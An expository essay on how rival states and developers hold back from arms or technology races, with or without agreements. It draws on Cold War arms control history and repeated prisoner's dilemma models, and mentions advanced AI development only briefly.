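# Implicit and explicit coordination among rival developers of powerful technologies

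## What it means for rivals to hold back with and without an agreement

Two states or companies competing to build a powerful technology may both be better off if both build less of it or build it more slowly. Holding back is hard because each fears that the other will carry on. Rivals have still done so, sometimes by matching each other's conduct without an agreement and sometimes by negotiating terms. Economists study the same problem among firms that keep prices high, and arms control scholars study it among hostile governments. The problem has recently arisen again with advanced artificial intelligence.

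The United States and the Soviet Union held back both with and without an agreement. On 20 April 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States would cut its production of the explosive materials used in nuclear weapons, plutonium by 20 percent and enriched uranium by 40 percent, counting earlier reductions. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, released a statement in Moscow at the same time about Soviet reductions. Neither side signed anything, and three days later Johnson (1964), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters that the announcements were not a new international agreement or contract and described the policy as "restraint by mutual example". On 31 July 1991 Presidents George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which ran to more than 700 pages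 with its associated documents. According to a White House (1991) fact sheet issued that day, START allowed twelve types of on-site inspection and required roughly sixty types of notification.

Implicit, or tacit, coordination is mutual restraint that rivals maintain by watching and responding to each other, without agreeing on terms. Explicit coordination is mutual restraint on terms the rivals have negotiated and stated. START is explicit. The 1964 cuts are closer to implicit coordination, but not purely implicit, because the two leaders had been writing to each other. Shortly before the announcements, Khrushchev wrote in *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson* that the two governments agreed in principle on parallel actions, but that the Soviet Union would decide the size of its own reduction.

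### A scale of six steps

Mixed cases like this are common. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that tacit and explicit bargaining are "not thoroughly separate concepts" and that various kinds of partial communication lie between them.

Unilateral restraint, in which one side holds back and its rival owes nothing in return, is at one end of the range. *Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) describes how Khrushchev reduced the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men between 1953 and 1961. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda and did not reciprocate. In 1961, after President Kennedy sought more money for missiles and called up reserves over Berlin, Khrushchev abandoned the reductions he had announced the year before.

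Restraint becomes tacit bargaining when one side holds back in order to change what its rival does. The political science article *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* defines tacit bargaining as an attempt to influence another state's policy through one's own behaviour instead of through diplomatic exchanges. It counts as bargaining because the result requires some voluntary conduct from both sides; a state that could compel its rival would not need to bargain. For example, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, yet neither side attacked the other's reconnaissance satellites. American officials told Congress and the press that they did not intend to destroy Soviet satellites, and the Soviet Union then showed similar restraint.

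Parallel declarations add a public promise, which each side makes separately and usually on condition that the other does the same. Besides the 1964 cuts, Bunn and Holloway cite the identical statements both governments made in 1963 supporting a United Nations resolution against putting weapons of mass destruction into orbit. The next step is a non-binding accord, a single text that the parties negotiate but do not intend to have legal force. European and North American governments adopted one at Stockholm in 1986, with detailed rules on military manoeuvres in Europe. A treaty puts negotiated terms into law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did this for the promise about weapons in orbit, but gave no one the right to inspect a rocket before launch. START, at the far end of the range, was a treaty with a verification regime, meaning agreed procedures for checking compliance, such as data exchanges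 and visits by inspectors.

Rivals can move from informal restraint to a formal agreement. The pledge to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit took four years to go from parallel declarations to a treaty, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 legally protected satellites that both sides had already left alone.

Even without negotiating, a rival that moves first can be more or less explicit about what it wants in return. Bunn and Holloway illustrate this with a government that takes nuclear warheads off some of its missiles. Under GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction), it announces the removal, invites its rival to do something similar, and takes further steps even if the rival doesn't respond at first. Under tit-for-tat, it removes the warheads without asking for anything, and removes more only after the rival has done something equivalent. Under conditional reciprocity,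 it states its terms beforehand, such as offering to remove a hundred warheads if the rival removes a hundred. Bunn and Holloway judge from the Cold War record that conditional reciprocity did best at drawing a response. That record consists of about nine episodes, and one of the most important, Gorbachev's 1988 announcement that he would cut half a million troops, carried no condition. Still, their finding suggests that implicit coordination works best when it comes close to an explicit offer.

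### Negotiated terms and binding terms

Whether rivals have negotiated their terms is a separate question from whether those terms bind them legally, though people often treat "informal" as if it meant "not negotiated". *Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World* (Kartchner and Pitman, 2002) supplies examples in which one occurs without the other. Diplomats negotiated the Stockholm document at length, but its paragraph 101 describes the measures as "politically binding", which is a way of keeping them out of the law of treaties. Conversely, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1974 that France's public statements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests over the South Pacific could bind it legally, although France had not negotiated them with anyone.

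A single settlement can combine legally and politically binding commitments. START did not limit sea-launched cruise missiles, but alongside the treaty each government made a politically binding declaration of how many long-range nuclear ones it planned to deploy, and accepted that the number would not exceed 880. Negotiators had plainly discussed that figure. Under the definition used here, the declarations are explicit coordination, as is the Stockholm document, because the rivals settled and stated the terms.

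Legally binding agreements are also hard to enforce. Kartchner and Pitman point out that international law has few means of enforcing them and that very few treaties contain specific remedies for violations. The injured party can withdraw, impose sanctions or rebuild the weapons it gave up, much as it could if no treaty existed. *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reprints a passage in which Schelling makes the same point about the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war. All the European participants in the Second World War had signed the protocol, but in Schelling's view this did not itself explain why they refrained from using gas. The protocol gave them an agreement they could keep if they chose, "under pain of reciprocity". A treaty can therefore depend on rivals watching each other, just as restraint without a treaty does.

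### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of why restraint is hard is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which police question two suspects separately and tempt each to inform on the other. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide once whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's decision. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
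|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B has the same payoffs. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Taking turns exploiting each other would give each an average of 2.5, which is still less than 3.

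A promise alone does not help either, because it does not change the payoffs in the table, and each side still does better by breaking its word. The rivals have reason to hold back only if something changes those payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, or if they face the choice repeatedly, so that a rival that races today to get the 5 can expect the other to race tomorrow.

Many races do not fit this table. According to *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, an arms race formally requires only that each side prefer escalating together with its rival to cutting back alone, which here means preferring 1 to 0. The other numbers can fall in any order. If the 3 and the 1 are swapped, a side gets 3 when both race and 1 when both hold back. That side still wants to race whatever its rival does, but it now also prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint. Game theorists call this deadlock. A government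 that expects to win might have these preferences, and neither a signal nor a treaty will bring it to hold back until those preferences change. If the 5 and the 3 in the original table are swapped instead, mutual restraint becomes the best result, each side races only out of fear that the other will, and reliable news about the rival may be enough to stop them both.

In practice, neither side can see the other's payoffs, and their preferences may follow different patterns. If a state that would gladly accept mutual restraint makes a generous first move towards a rival with deadlock preferences, it receives a payoff of 0 until it notices its mistake. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) therefore compared unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation under several patterns of preference. It also allowed for rivals who misrepresent their aims, for poor intelligence,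 and for moves that the other side misreads.

### The idea that enemies can cooperate on arms

The table has one cell worth 3 to both sides and another worth 1 to both, which would be impossible if one side's gain were always the other's loss. *The Strategy of Conflict* is largely about such mixed contests, in which opponents also depend on each other. Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin applied the idea to weapons in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They considered "the possibility of reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies" the essential feature of arms control. Jervis quotes this phrase in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* when explaining why the idea was new. In the late 1950s, most people who cared about disarmament thought it would either have to wait for better political relations or produce them. Plenty of hardened cold warriors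 accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about something, but Schelling and Halperin placed the common interest in military policy itself, where the conflict seemed sharpest.

The idea that enemies' common interests can be inseparable from their conflict was once unfamiliar. In his preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalls that John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had been a defence minister in Britain's Labour government, told him how much the book had done for his thinking. No particular argument had made the difference. Strachey had known that enemies could have interests in common, but had assumed that these were separable from the conflict.

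Rivals can have a common interest in holding back without trusting each other. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted in *Daedalus* in 2005), Schelling suggested that two governments might find it hard to reach any real understanding unless they could first admit that they thoroughly distrusted each other.

### A simple limit and observable feedback

Rivals who do not negotiate still have to settle on the same limit. Schelling thought that this limit must differ in kind from the alternatives, because neither side can guess which point on a sliding scale the other has in mind. His example in *The Strategy of Conflict* is poison gas in the Second World War. Both sides could recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have required them to agree on how much, where and against whom. American help to the French in Indochina had a similar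 limit, since the United States supplied material but not people. A government can show that it is sending no troops by sending none, but it has no comparable way of showing that it will send a few and then stop. A simple limit is therefore one that both sides can recognise without negotiating and can state in a sentence.

Rivals may accept an obvious limit even if it is unfair to one of them. Schelling asked people to name heads or tails without communicating. If both players named heads, player A got $3 and player B got $2; if both named tails, the sums were reversed; if they differed, neither got anything. Sixteen of the 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 in B's, although B would have got more if both had named tails. Heads comes first in the phrase "heads or tails", and each expected the other to think of it. The sample was small and informal and the stakes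 were imaginary, but the result suggests why a government might accept a limit that favours its rival when no other limit is obvious to both.

Each side must also be able to see, soon and reliably, whether the other is holding back, which is called observable feedback. Schelling believed that by 1960 American and Soviet bombers on patrol were already keeping to certain lines that neither government had spelled out to the other. Each government showed where the lines were by staying on its own side of them, and could probably tell, at least to some extent, when the other crossed.

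One of the two conditions can be met without the other, as the 1964 cuts show. Khrushchev's promise to stop building two large plutonium reactors was simple, and a satellite can photograph a building site where work has stopped. A percentage cut in enriched uranium is a matter of degree and takes place inside a closed plant. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* records that when the Americans suggested they might accept inspection of plants that had shut down, the Soviet ambassador replied that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament".

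START included limits that rivals could have reached only by negotiating. Under its counting rules, an American bomber equipped for as many as twenty long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and a Soviet bomber equipped for as many as sixteen counted as eight. Kartchner and Pitman infer that, in general, parallel statements work only for relatively simple kinds of behaviour or weapons. If they are right, restraint without an agreement should last where the limit is simple and violations show quickly. Where either condition is missing, rivals can be expected to turn to negotiation and inspection, or fail to hold back.

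Schelling's *Daedalus* essay gives a reason to doubt that the rule is so neat, which is that some aims are too complicated to write into an agreement. Both superpowers stood to gain if each built forces that could survive an attack but were of little use for launching one. Schelling thought it might be impossible to negotiate a list of the weapons that qualified, and that new technology would soon make any such list obsolete. The governments might do better to build such forces without an agreement and let the other side infer why, at the risk that it would infer wrongly. If the United States shifted towards missile submarines because they were hard to destroy and had no need to fire quickly, Soviet planners might not see the motive, or realise that the Americans expected something similar in return.

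## When restraint without an agreement holds

When rivals face the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, a rival that races today may lose more later than it gains now. Whether it does depends mainly on how patient the rivals are, how soon they notice that another is racing, and how often they wrongly believe that one is.

Game theorists use letters for the payoffs in the earlier table: T (for temptation) is the 5 for racing alone, R the 3 for mutual restraint, P the 1 for mutual racing, and S the 0 for holding back alone. Future payoffs count for less than present ones, so each side multiplies a payoff by a discount factor, d, once for each period it has to wait. At d = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next period is worth 2.7 now, and a payoff of 3 in every period, starting now, is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30.

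A low discount factor can mean that a government is impatient, or that it thinks the contest may soon end. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an introduction to how states cooperate with no government above them, gives the example of leaders in their final term, who probably care less about later payoffs than leaders who expect re-election. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. Oye doubts that this matters much between states, because governments seldom know when the last round will be. It could matter more in a race to build one particular thing first, if both sides can tell when the race is about to end.

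### How long cheating goes unanswered

Suppose each side holds back until it learns that the other has raced, and from then on races for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. The threat is credible because a side whose rival is going to race does better by racing too. If the victim needs L periods to find out and respond, a cheat gets T for L periods and P ever after. Holding back is worth R/(1 − d), and cheating is worth (T(1 − d^L) + P × d^L)/(1 − d), where d^L is d multiplied by itself L times. Restraint holds when the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

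d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. So d has to be at least 0.50 if the victim responds after one period, 0.71 if it responds after two, and 0.84 if it responds after four. A rival with a discount factor of 0.9 will hold back if the victim would respond within six periods, but will cheat if the response would take seven. With a discount factor of 0.6, it will hold back only if the victim would respond after one period.

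A period has no fixed length. Downs and colleagues treat it as the time a state needs to respond, so rivals who can respond to each other within a week play one game a week. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) replaces periods with a yearly discount rate and a detection lag, which is the time a rival takes to learn of a violation and respond. His condition is the one above in another form. With the payoffs used here, restraint holds if the discount rate multiplied by the lag is no more than about 0.69. A government that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year will hold back if it expects a response within about seven years. At 50 per cent a year, the response must be expected within about seventeen months. Halving the lag therefore helps restraint as much as halving the discount rate, and improving a rival's sensors is usually easier than making a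 government more patient.

Fearon also finds that unequal arrangements are harder to sustain, because the rival that gets less is more tempted to cheat. Suppose a limit gives one rival 4 and the other 2, instead of 3 each. For the rival that gets 2, the right-hand side of the condition rises from 0.5 to 0.75. With d = 0.9, that rival will hold back if cheating would go unanswered for two periods, but not for three. Rivals who settle on an unequal limit therefore need to detect cheating faster to keep it. A rival that would suffer badly from an open race is an exception, because it will accept a worse deal.

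### Cheating that may never come to light

So far the victim always finds out in the end. Suppose instead that it notices each period of cheating only with probability q, and that if it does notice, it races from the next period on. A side that cheats for one period gains T − R. If its rival notices, it loses R − P in every later period, a loss worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Restraint holds when that loss, multiplied by the chance of suffering it, is at least as large as the gain:

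q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R)/(d(R − P))

Poor intelligence can be enough to deter a patient rival. At d = 0.9, a rival that cheats gains 2 and risks losing 18, so a detection rate of 0.11 is enough to deter it. At d = 0.6, it gains the same amount but risks losing only 3, so the detection rate has to be at least 0.67.

The calculation assumes that the victim cannot infer cheating from its own falling payoff. That is reasonable for many weapons, since a rival's secret stockpile may do a state no harm until there is a crisis. It is less reasonable for a firm that is losing customers, which affects how far evidence from markets applies to arms. The calculation also assumes that a government will act when it notices possible cheating, but its advisers may only disagree over an ambiguous photograph.

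### When a breakout decides the race

Both conditions assume that the payoff to a side that cheats eventually falls back to P. That side may avoid this through a breakout, a rapid or secret advance past a limit. If it gets W in each period after a breakout, W replaces P in the first condition, and restraint holds when d^L is at least (T − R)/(T − W). Once W is as large as R, the right-hand side is 1 or more, and no discount factor below 1 can satisfy the condition. Greater patience no longer helps, because a patient government also puts more weight on a permanent advantage.

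A possible breakout can undermine restraint even if its success is uncertain. Suppose a breakout either succeeds and gives the cheat a permanent payoff of 5, or fails and leaves both sides racing for a payoff of 1. If the chance of success is a half, W is 3 on average, and restraint fails however patient the rivals are. If the chance is a quarter, W is 2, and a side with a discount factor of 0.9 will hold back only if it expects its rival to respond within three periods, instead of six.

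Oye makes a similar distinction between kinds of military decision. Where attackers have the advantage, a surprise attack is close to a game played once, because it changes the options and payoffs in every later round. Annual military budgets are closer to a repeated game, since raising spending this year leaves much the same choice next year. For restraint to hold, the detection lag therefore has to be shorter than the response window, the time a side has to answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. With advanced AI, growing computing power may shorten that window.

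One remedy is to divide a large step into small ones. Schelling imagines two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money. If they pay in small instalments and each can stop when the other does, neither risks more than one instalment. Oye suggests treating arms reductions the same way. This works only if the dangerous step can be divided, and a state gains little from a gradual reduction if its rival can still break out in a single move.

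### False alarms

If neither side ever makes a mistake, a harsh threat costs nothing, because nobody has to carry it out. If they do make mistakes, somebody eventually will. Take d = 0.9 again, so that permanent restraint is worth 30 to each side and permanent racing 10. Suppose that in each period there is a 10 per cent chance that one side wrongly concludes that the other has cheated. If the response is to race for good, the value of restraint, V, has to satisfy

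V = 3 + 0.9 × (0.9 × V + 0.1 × 10)

which makes V about 20.5. False alarms have removed nearly half of what the rivals gained by holding back, although neither has cheated.

Rivals can recover much of the loss with a more forgiving response, such as racing for a few periods after an alarm and then returning to restraint. The table shows the results with the same payoffs and false-alarm rate. The last column gives the lowest probability of real cheating setting off an alarm that is still enough to deter it.

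| Response to an alarm | Value of restraint to each side | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Race for good | 20.5 | 31% |
| Race for three periods, then hold back | 26.1 | 61% |
| Race for two periods, then hold back | 27.1 | 79% |
| Race for one period, then hold back | Restraint fails | No rate is enough |

Forgiveness does better under noise, but only if the rivals can detect most real violations. One period of retaliation is never enough to deter cheating here, because the cheat gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next period, a loss worth only 1.8 now. False alarms also make deterrence harder, because a side that may face retaliation anyway has less to lose by cheating. Without false alarms, the threat to race permanently needed a detection rate of only 11 per cent.

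Mistakes also cause trouble under tit-for-tat, in which each side copies the other's last move. If A wrongly believes that B has cheated, A races in the next period. B copies A in the period after that, A then copies B, and they take turns racing. Each averages 2.5 a period (ignoring discounting) instead of 3, until another mistake either restores restraint or sets both racing at once. Oye notes that tit-for-tat's well-known success in repeated games depends on players being able to tell cooperation from defection. Either side can stop the alternation by occasionally ignoring an apparent violation, but a rival that expects this has more reason to cheat.

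The effect of a mistake also depends on who knows about it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, distinguish public misperceptions, which eventually lead to cooperation, from private ones, which lead to conflict. If both sides know that an alarm has sounded, B can recognise A's retaliation as a response to the alarm and wait for the retaliation to end. If only A knows about the alarm, the retaliation looks to B like an unprovoked violation.

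Having more rivals increases the chances of error and makes it harder to retaliate against only the violator. Between two rivals, racing in response to a violation punishes the side responsible, but among twenty it also harms the other eighteen, who may respond in turn. Oye's historical example is the alliance system of 1914, in which retaliating against one member amounted to retaliating against all. A larger group is also more likely to include a developer who cares little about the future or cannot tell whether the others are holding back.

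### Why a tacit limit has to be simple

These conditions show when rivals can sustain a limit, but not which limit they will choose. Many limits could satisfy them, and the rivals will usually disagree about which is best. Fearon therefore argues that cooperation involves two problems, first bargaining over the terms and then enforcing them. A long time horizon, he argues, makes enforcement easier but can make bargaining harder. In his model, two states prefer different deals, and each holds out hoping the other will give way. In one example, each state's preferred deal is worth 20 per cent more to it than the other deal, and both states discount the future at 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they have a 63 per cent chance of settling within a year, and the average delay is one year. By the same formula, if they discounted at 1 per cent a year, the average delay would be ten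 years. The model allows only two deals. Fearon acknowledges that if the states could propose compromises, it is unclear in theory how long they would take to settle.

Rivals coordinating tacitly cannot exchange offers, so they need a focal point, an outcome that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. In one of the puzzles in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asked people to imagine commanding one of two forces on a map. Each commander wanted as much land as possible without a fight, and had to choose a line for his troops in advance without talking to the other. If the lines overlapped or left a wide gap, the two forces would clash. Fourteen players on each side drew their line exactly along the river. The other fifteen players drew fourteen different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have avoided a clash. The river stood out because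 it was the only one on the map. A road might have served as well if there had not been several.

A focal point also gives a side somewhere to stop. A negotiator who has asked for 60 per cent and comes down to 50 can plausibly refuse to go further, but one who comes down to 49 will seem ready to keep conceding. Schelling thought focal points helped to limit the Korean War. The 38th parallel and the river along Korea's northern border were lines that both sides could recognise, and there was an obvious difference between atomic weapons and all others. He doubted that the two sides could have tacitly settled on a maximum size of atomic weapon, since no size was obvious enough.

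Schelling suggested that rivals also respect such lines because, once they have crossed one, they cannot be sure of finding another in time. This has much the same effect as a grim trigger, since each side can expect a crossing to lead to a long breakdown even if no one has threatened it. Like a grim trigger, it is also vulnerable to error, because a single mistaken report can end the arrangement if no other line is available.

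Another of Schelling's puzzles is relevant to limits that involve several things. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax without talking to each other. Twelve of the sixteen players chose the proportional split, in which the richer person pays $15 and the poorer $10. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, which might have been relevant to a fair division, most players split the tax equally instead. With so many possible formulas, proportionality no longer stood out. The groups were small and the games artificial, so the figures are weak evidence of how often governments would succeed. But they suggest that additional information can make tacit coordination harder, even when it would help negotiators reach a fairer result.

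The same thing would happen with a limit on the number, size, range and location of missiles. If each of the four had four plausible values, the rivals would have 256 combinations to choose from and no way of proposing one. Complicated limits are also harder to monitor. A single sighting proves that a rival has broken a complete ban, but an observer checking a limit of a hundred missiles has to count them. Each additional restriction also adds a chance of error. If five restrictions each produce a false alarm in 2 per cent of periods, nearly 10 per cent of periods will have at least one, the rate that cut the value of restraint from 30 to 20.5 under a grim trigger.

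Written terms can still be unclear. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted the Basic Principles Agreement on détente, but Oye notes that they had markedly different ideas of what would violate it. Neither could reliably answer a violation in kind if the other did not think it had committed one.

### Unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation

Downs and colleagues compared these three ways of slowing an arms race. According to Oye, whose essay introduced theirs in the same journal issue, their comparison emphasised the rivals' preferences and two practical abilities, which he calls recognition and control. Recognition is the ability to tell whether the rival has cooperated, and control is the ability to make one's own government and armed forces carry out the chosen response.

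A state acting alone can try to change the payoffs. In Oye's example, a superpower buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones, so it has less to gain from a surprise attack and its rival has less to fear from holding back. Downs and colleagues show that this may not slow the race. Suppose A builds defences that make each of B's weapons 10 per cent less effective. B now needs roughly 10 per cent more weapons, at roughly 10 per cent more cost, to achieve any given objective. If B cuts its objectives by about 10 per cent in response, it builds as many weapons as before, and if it cuts them by less, it builds more. A cannot predict the result without knowing how sensitive B is to cost.

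Tacit bargaining asks more of both sides, because each has to interpret the other's conduct correctly and respond to it. Downs and colleagues identify four sources of uncertainty that can prevent this, and each can be related to the conditions above:

- **Imperfect intelligence** lengthens the detection lag and lowers the chance of catching a cheat.
- **Problems of interpretation** turn harmless conduct into false alarms, or lead a government to overlook a concession.
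- **Problems of control** produce violations that no leader ordered, which a rival may be unable to tell from deliberate ones.
- **Strategic misrepresentation** lets a state that intends to race pose as one that would reciprocate.

Leaders can fail to control their own government's weapons policy even when they know what they want. By one account, President Kennedy had ordered American missiles out of Turkey before the Cuban missile crisis, and found during the crisis that they were still there. Downs and colleagues note that a later study challenged that account, but leaders can face this problem even if the account is wrong. According to Oye, arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has made a concession in return. A government may also find it easier to win support at home for a constant policy than for one that changes with the rival's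 conduct. Negotiators can reduce some of the uncertainty by defining violations and arranging surveillance, but they cannot remove a rival's reasons for misrepresenting its aims.

Downs and colleagues drew their examples from arms races that did not end in war. They reproduce a list of eight by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, which runs from the Anglo-French race of 1840 to 1866 to the American-Soviet race that began in 1946. This is a sensible way to find cases in which restraint might have worked, but it cannot show how often failed restraint led to war. Which races qualify also depends on the dates assigned to them. The list includes the race between England and Germany from 1898 to 1912, although the two countries were at war in 1914.

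Tacit bargaining can continue after rivals have signed a treaty. Downs and Rocke (1990), in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, describe it as a third path between war and negotiation that is especially relevant to keeping treaties in force. A state that suspects a minor violation must decide whether to ignore it, match it or retaliate more severely, and its rival will draw conclusions from the choice.

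### Not knowing which game the rival is playing

The main objection to this theory is that governments have to guess each other's payoffs. Fearon observes that scholars applying these games have the same trouble, and that working out the right preferences is often so difficult or controversial that the exercise seems pointless. Most of the argument ends up being over what each state wants and what would count as cooperating.

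Scholars also disagree about what to infer from an arms race. Oye cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice that scholars who see conflict should first suspect deadlock preferences on at least one side. Fearon thinks this can be a mistake. Two governments may both want restraint and still keep racing because each is holding out for better terms. A rival would see more weapons in either case.

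Uncertainty about a rival's preferences matters less if a government can discover early that it has misjudged the rival, and can survive the mistake. Suppose A does not know whether B would reciprocate restraint or race whatever A did. A can hold back until it learns what B is doing, or race from the start. With d = 0.9 and a lag of one period before A learns, holding back is worth 30 if B reciprocates and 9 if it doesn't. Racing from the start is worth 14 if B would have reciprocated and 10 if not. A should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that B will reciprocate is at least 6 per cent. This threshold rises to 36 per cent with a lag of four periods and 79 per cent with a lag of six.

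A side that holds back alone may put its survival at risk. The earlier conditions leave out S, the payoff from holding back alone, because they cover only whether a side would cheat on a rival that is holding back. But S matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to start. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, warns that policies which benefit everyone if others cooperate "may bring disaster if they do not." If A's payoff from one period of holding back alone is −50 instead of 0, A has to be at least 76 per cent confident that B will reciprocate, even with a lag of only one period.

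The payoffs can also change during the race. In the repeated game, they stay much the same from round to round, a condition Oye calls restrictive in practice. In later work on arming, Fearon describes how they might shift. A state that arms to deter its rival has to pay for the weapons, so it finds the status quo less attractive. This makes its rival less secure and gives it a reason to arm too. Two states that would once have settled for mutual restraint may therefore become harder to satisfy, even if neither ever wanted the other's territory.

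*Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* used a computer simulation to combine several of these difficulties. State A did not know whether State B would reciprocate, answer each cooperative gesture with a smaller one, or keep building at its old rate whatever A did. The simulation tested seven strategies for A against each type of rival and calculated which worked best for every combination of probabilities that A might assign to the three types. Both states began by building at the rate that suited each of them individually, so a failed gesture could not make the race much worse. This made tacit bargaining look safer than it would for rivals who already had some restraint to lose. The simulation also gave the states a biased view of each other's conduct. A larger bias would have made tacit bargaining almost impossible, while a smaller one, according to the article, would have been "historically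 naive".

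## What treaties and inspections add, and what they cost

Rivals who keep misreading each other's conduct can try to negotiate a treaty that states what each has promised. The treaty can also let each look inside the other's territory. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call an agreement without inspectors or other cooperative monitoring a closed deal, and one that allows inspectors or overflights, or requires reports, an open deal. Under a closed deal, each side checks on the other with spies and national technical means, which are its own tools for watching from outside, chiefly satellites, radar and seismic sensors. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s were closed deals. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of land-based missiles, was an open deal.

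### What a text adds on its own

A written agreement can define what counts as a violation. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, observes that tacit and oral agreements rarely specify what each side must do or what happens if it fails. His example is the American and Israeli intelligence services, which share information and also quietly spy on each other. The two countries have signed accords to clarify the limits, beginning with a secret one in 1951, but it can still be hard to tell cheating from the spying that each side expects.

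Clear definitions can help even if nobody's sensors improve. Suppose an agreed definition cut the rate of false alarms in the earlier grim-trigger example from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Restraint would then be worth 26.9 instead of 20.5. The rivals could also manage with poorer intelligence, since a 15 per cent chance of detecting real cheating, rather than 31 per cent, would be enough to deter it.

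In *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*, Verdier (2015) models another drawback of vague agreements. Two countries want to exercise the same right. If their agreement gives it to one, that country gains, say, 3 and the other loses 1, for a joint gain of 2. If the agreement is unclear, both claim the right and neither gains anything. An agreement that settles every situation is therefore worth 2 a round on average, and one that settles half is worth 1. Verdier's example is the Proliferation Security Initiative, a non-binding statement that urges governments to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. The United States and Russia seemed to agree about Iran and North Korea, but not about shipments to Pakistan or about boarding another country's ship on the high seas.

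Negotiators can also choose a limit that is easier to check. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which produced agreements in 1972, American satellites could reliably count Soviet missile launchers but not the missiles themselves. According to Coe and Vaynman, the negotiators therefore limited silos and submarines instead. SALT I also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could discuss doubtful cases before retaliating.

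Lipson adds that, by convention, a state that signs a treaty stakes its reputation on its promise, which makes the promise more credible. Ratification can also add credibility, because a government that spends months winning over its legislature shows that it takes the commitment seriously. A state known for breaking its word has less reputation to lose, so signing a treaty adds less credibility to its promise.

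Rivals who agree on a definition still need a way to find out what is happening inside a closed building. In 1967 an American official said that the United States could often find a foreign nuclear plant on its own, but that what went on inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection."

### Why governments stay informal

According to Lipson, informal agreements are the most common form of international cooperation, and governments choose them because they are quick to conclude, attract less attention than treaties, need no ratification, and are easy to revise or abandon. Governments also use them for major matters, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to end the Cuban missile crisis.

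SALT II shows the advantages and drawbacks of observing a treaty's limits without ratifying it. President Carter signed the treaty in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. In May 1982, President Reagan complained that it "simply legitimizes an arms race", and later that month he promised that the United States "would not undercut" it. He could thus keep the limits, as long as the Soviet Union did too, without asking the Senate to approve a treaty he had attacked. But he did not say which parts the United States would observe.

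Verdier asks how informal agreements survive when they are so easy to break. In his model, some countries cooperate whatever their partner does, while others have prisoner's dilemma preferences and are tempted to cheat. Because informal promises are easy to make, a cooperative country cannot easily tell which kind of partner it has and may be exploited indefinitely. Verdier's solution is an outside option, meaning another partner to turn to. If every country has one, informal cooperation can last even among countries with a mild form of the prisoner's dilemma. He finds that great powers used informal security arrangements more freely when alignments were loose, as in the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe and after the Cold War, than when they were rigid.

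An outside option is seldom available in a race between two powers. The United States could not respond to Soviet cheating by choosing a different rival, so Verdier's result suggests that informal restraint between the superpowers should have been fragile. But Verdier also assumes that a country has no way to enforce a non-binding promise, and rivals can retaliate without a legal basis. In Fearon's example, a country could protect its reconnaissance satellites by implicitly threatening to shoot down its rival's in return. When retaliation is this easy, rivals may not need an outside option.

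### Holding out for better terms

Fearon identified a problem for rivals who negotiate, which is that expecting to deal with each other for a long time makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach. A government may hold out for better terms because it would benefit from them for as long as the agreement lasts. The more it values the future, the more those terms are worth to it and the less it minds waiting.

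Uncertainty gives governments another reason to wait. In a second version of Fearon's model, neither side knows how much the other suffers while there is no agreement. The side that suffers less can hold out longer, and it proves its strength by doing so. With the numbers Fearon uses, the average delay is nearly eleven years if both sides discount the future at 10 per cent a year. Delays are shorter if both sides suffer a great deal without an agreement, or if the benefits of cooperating are short-lived.

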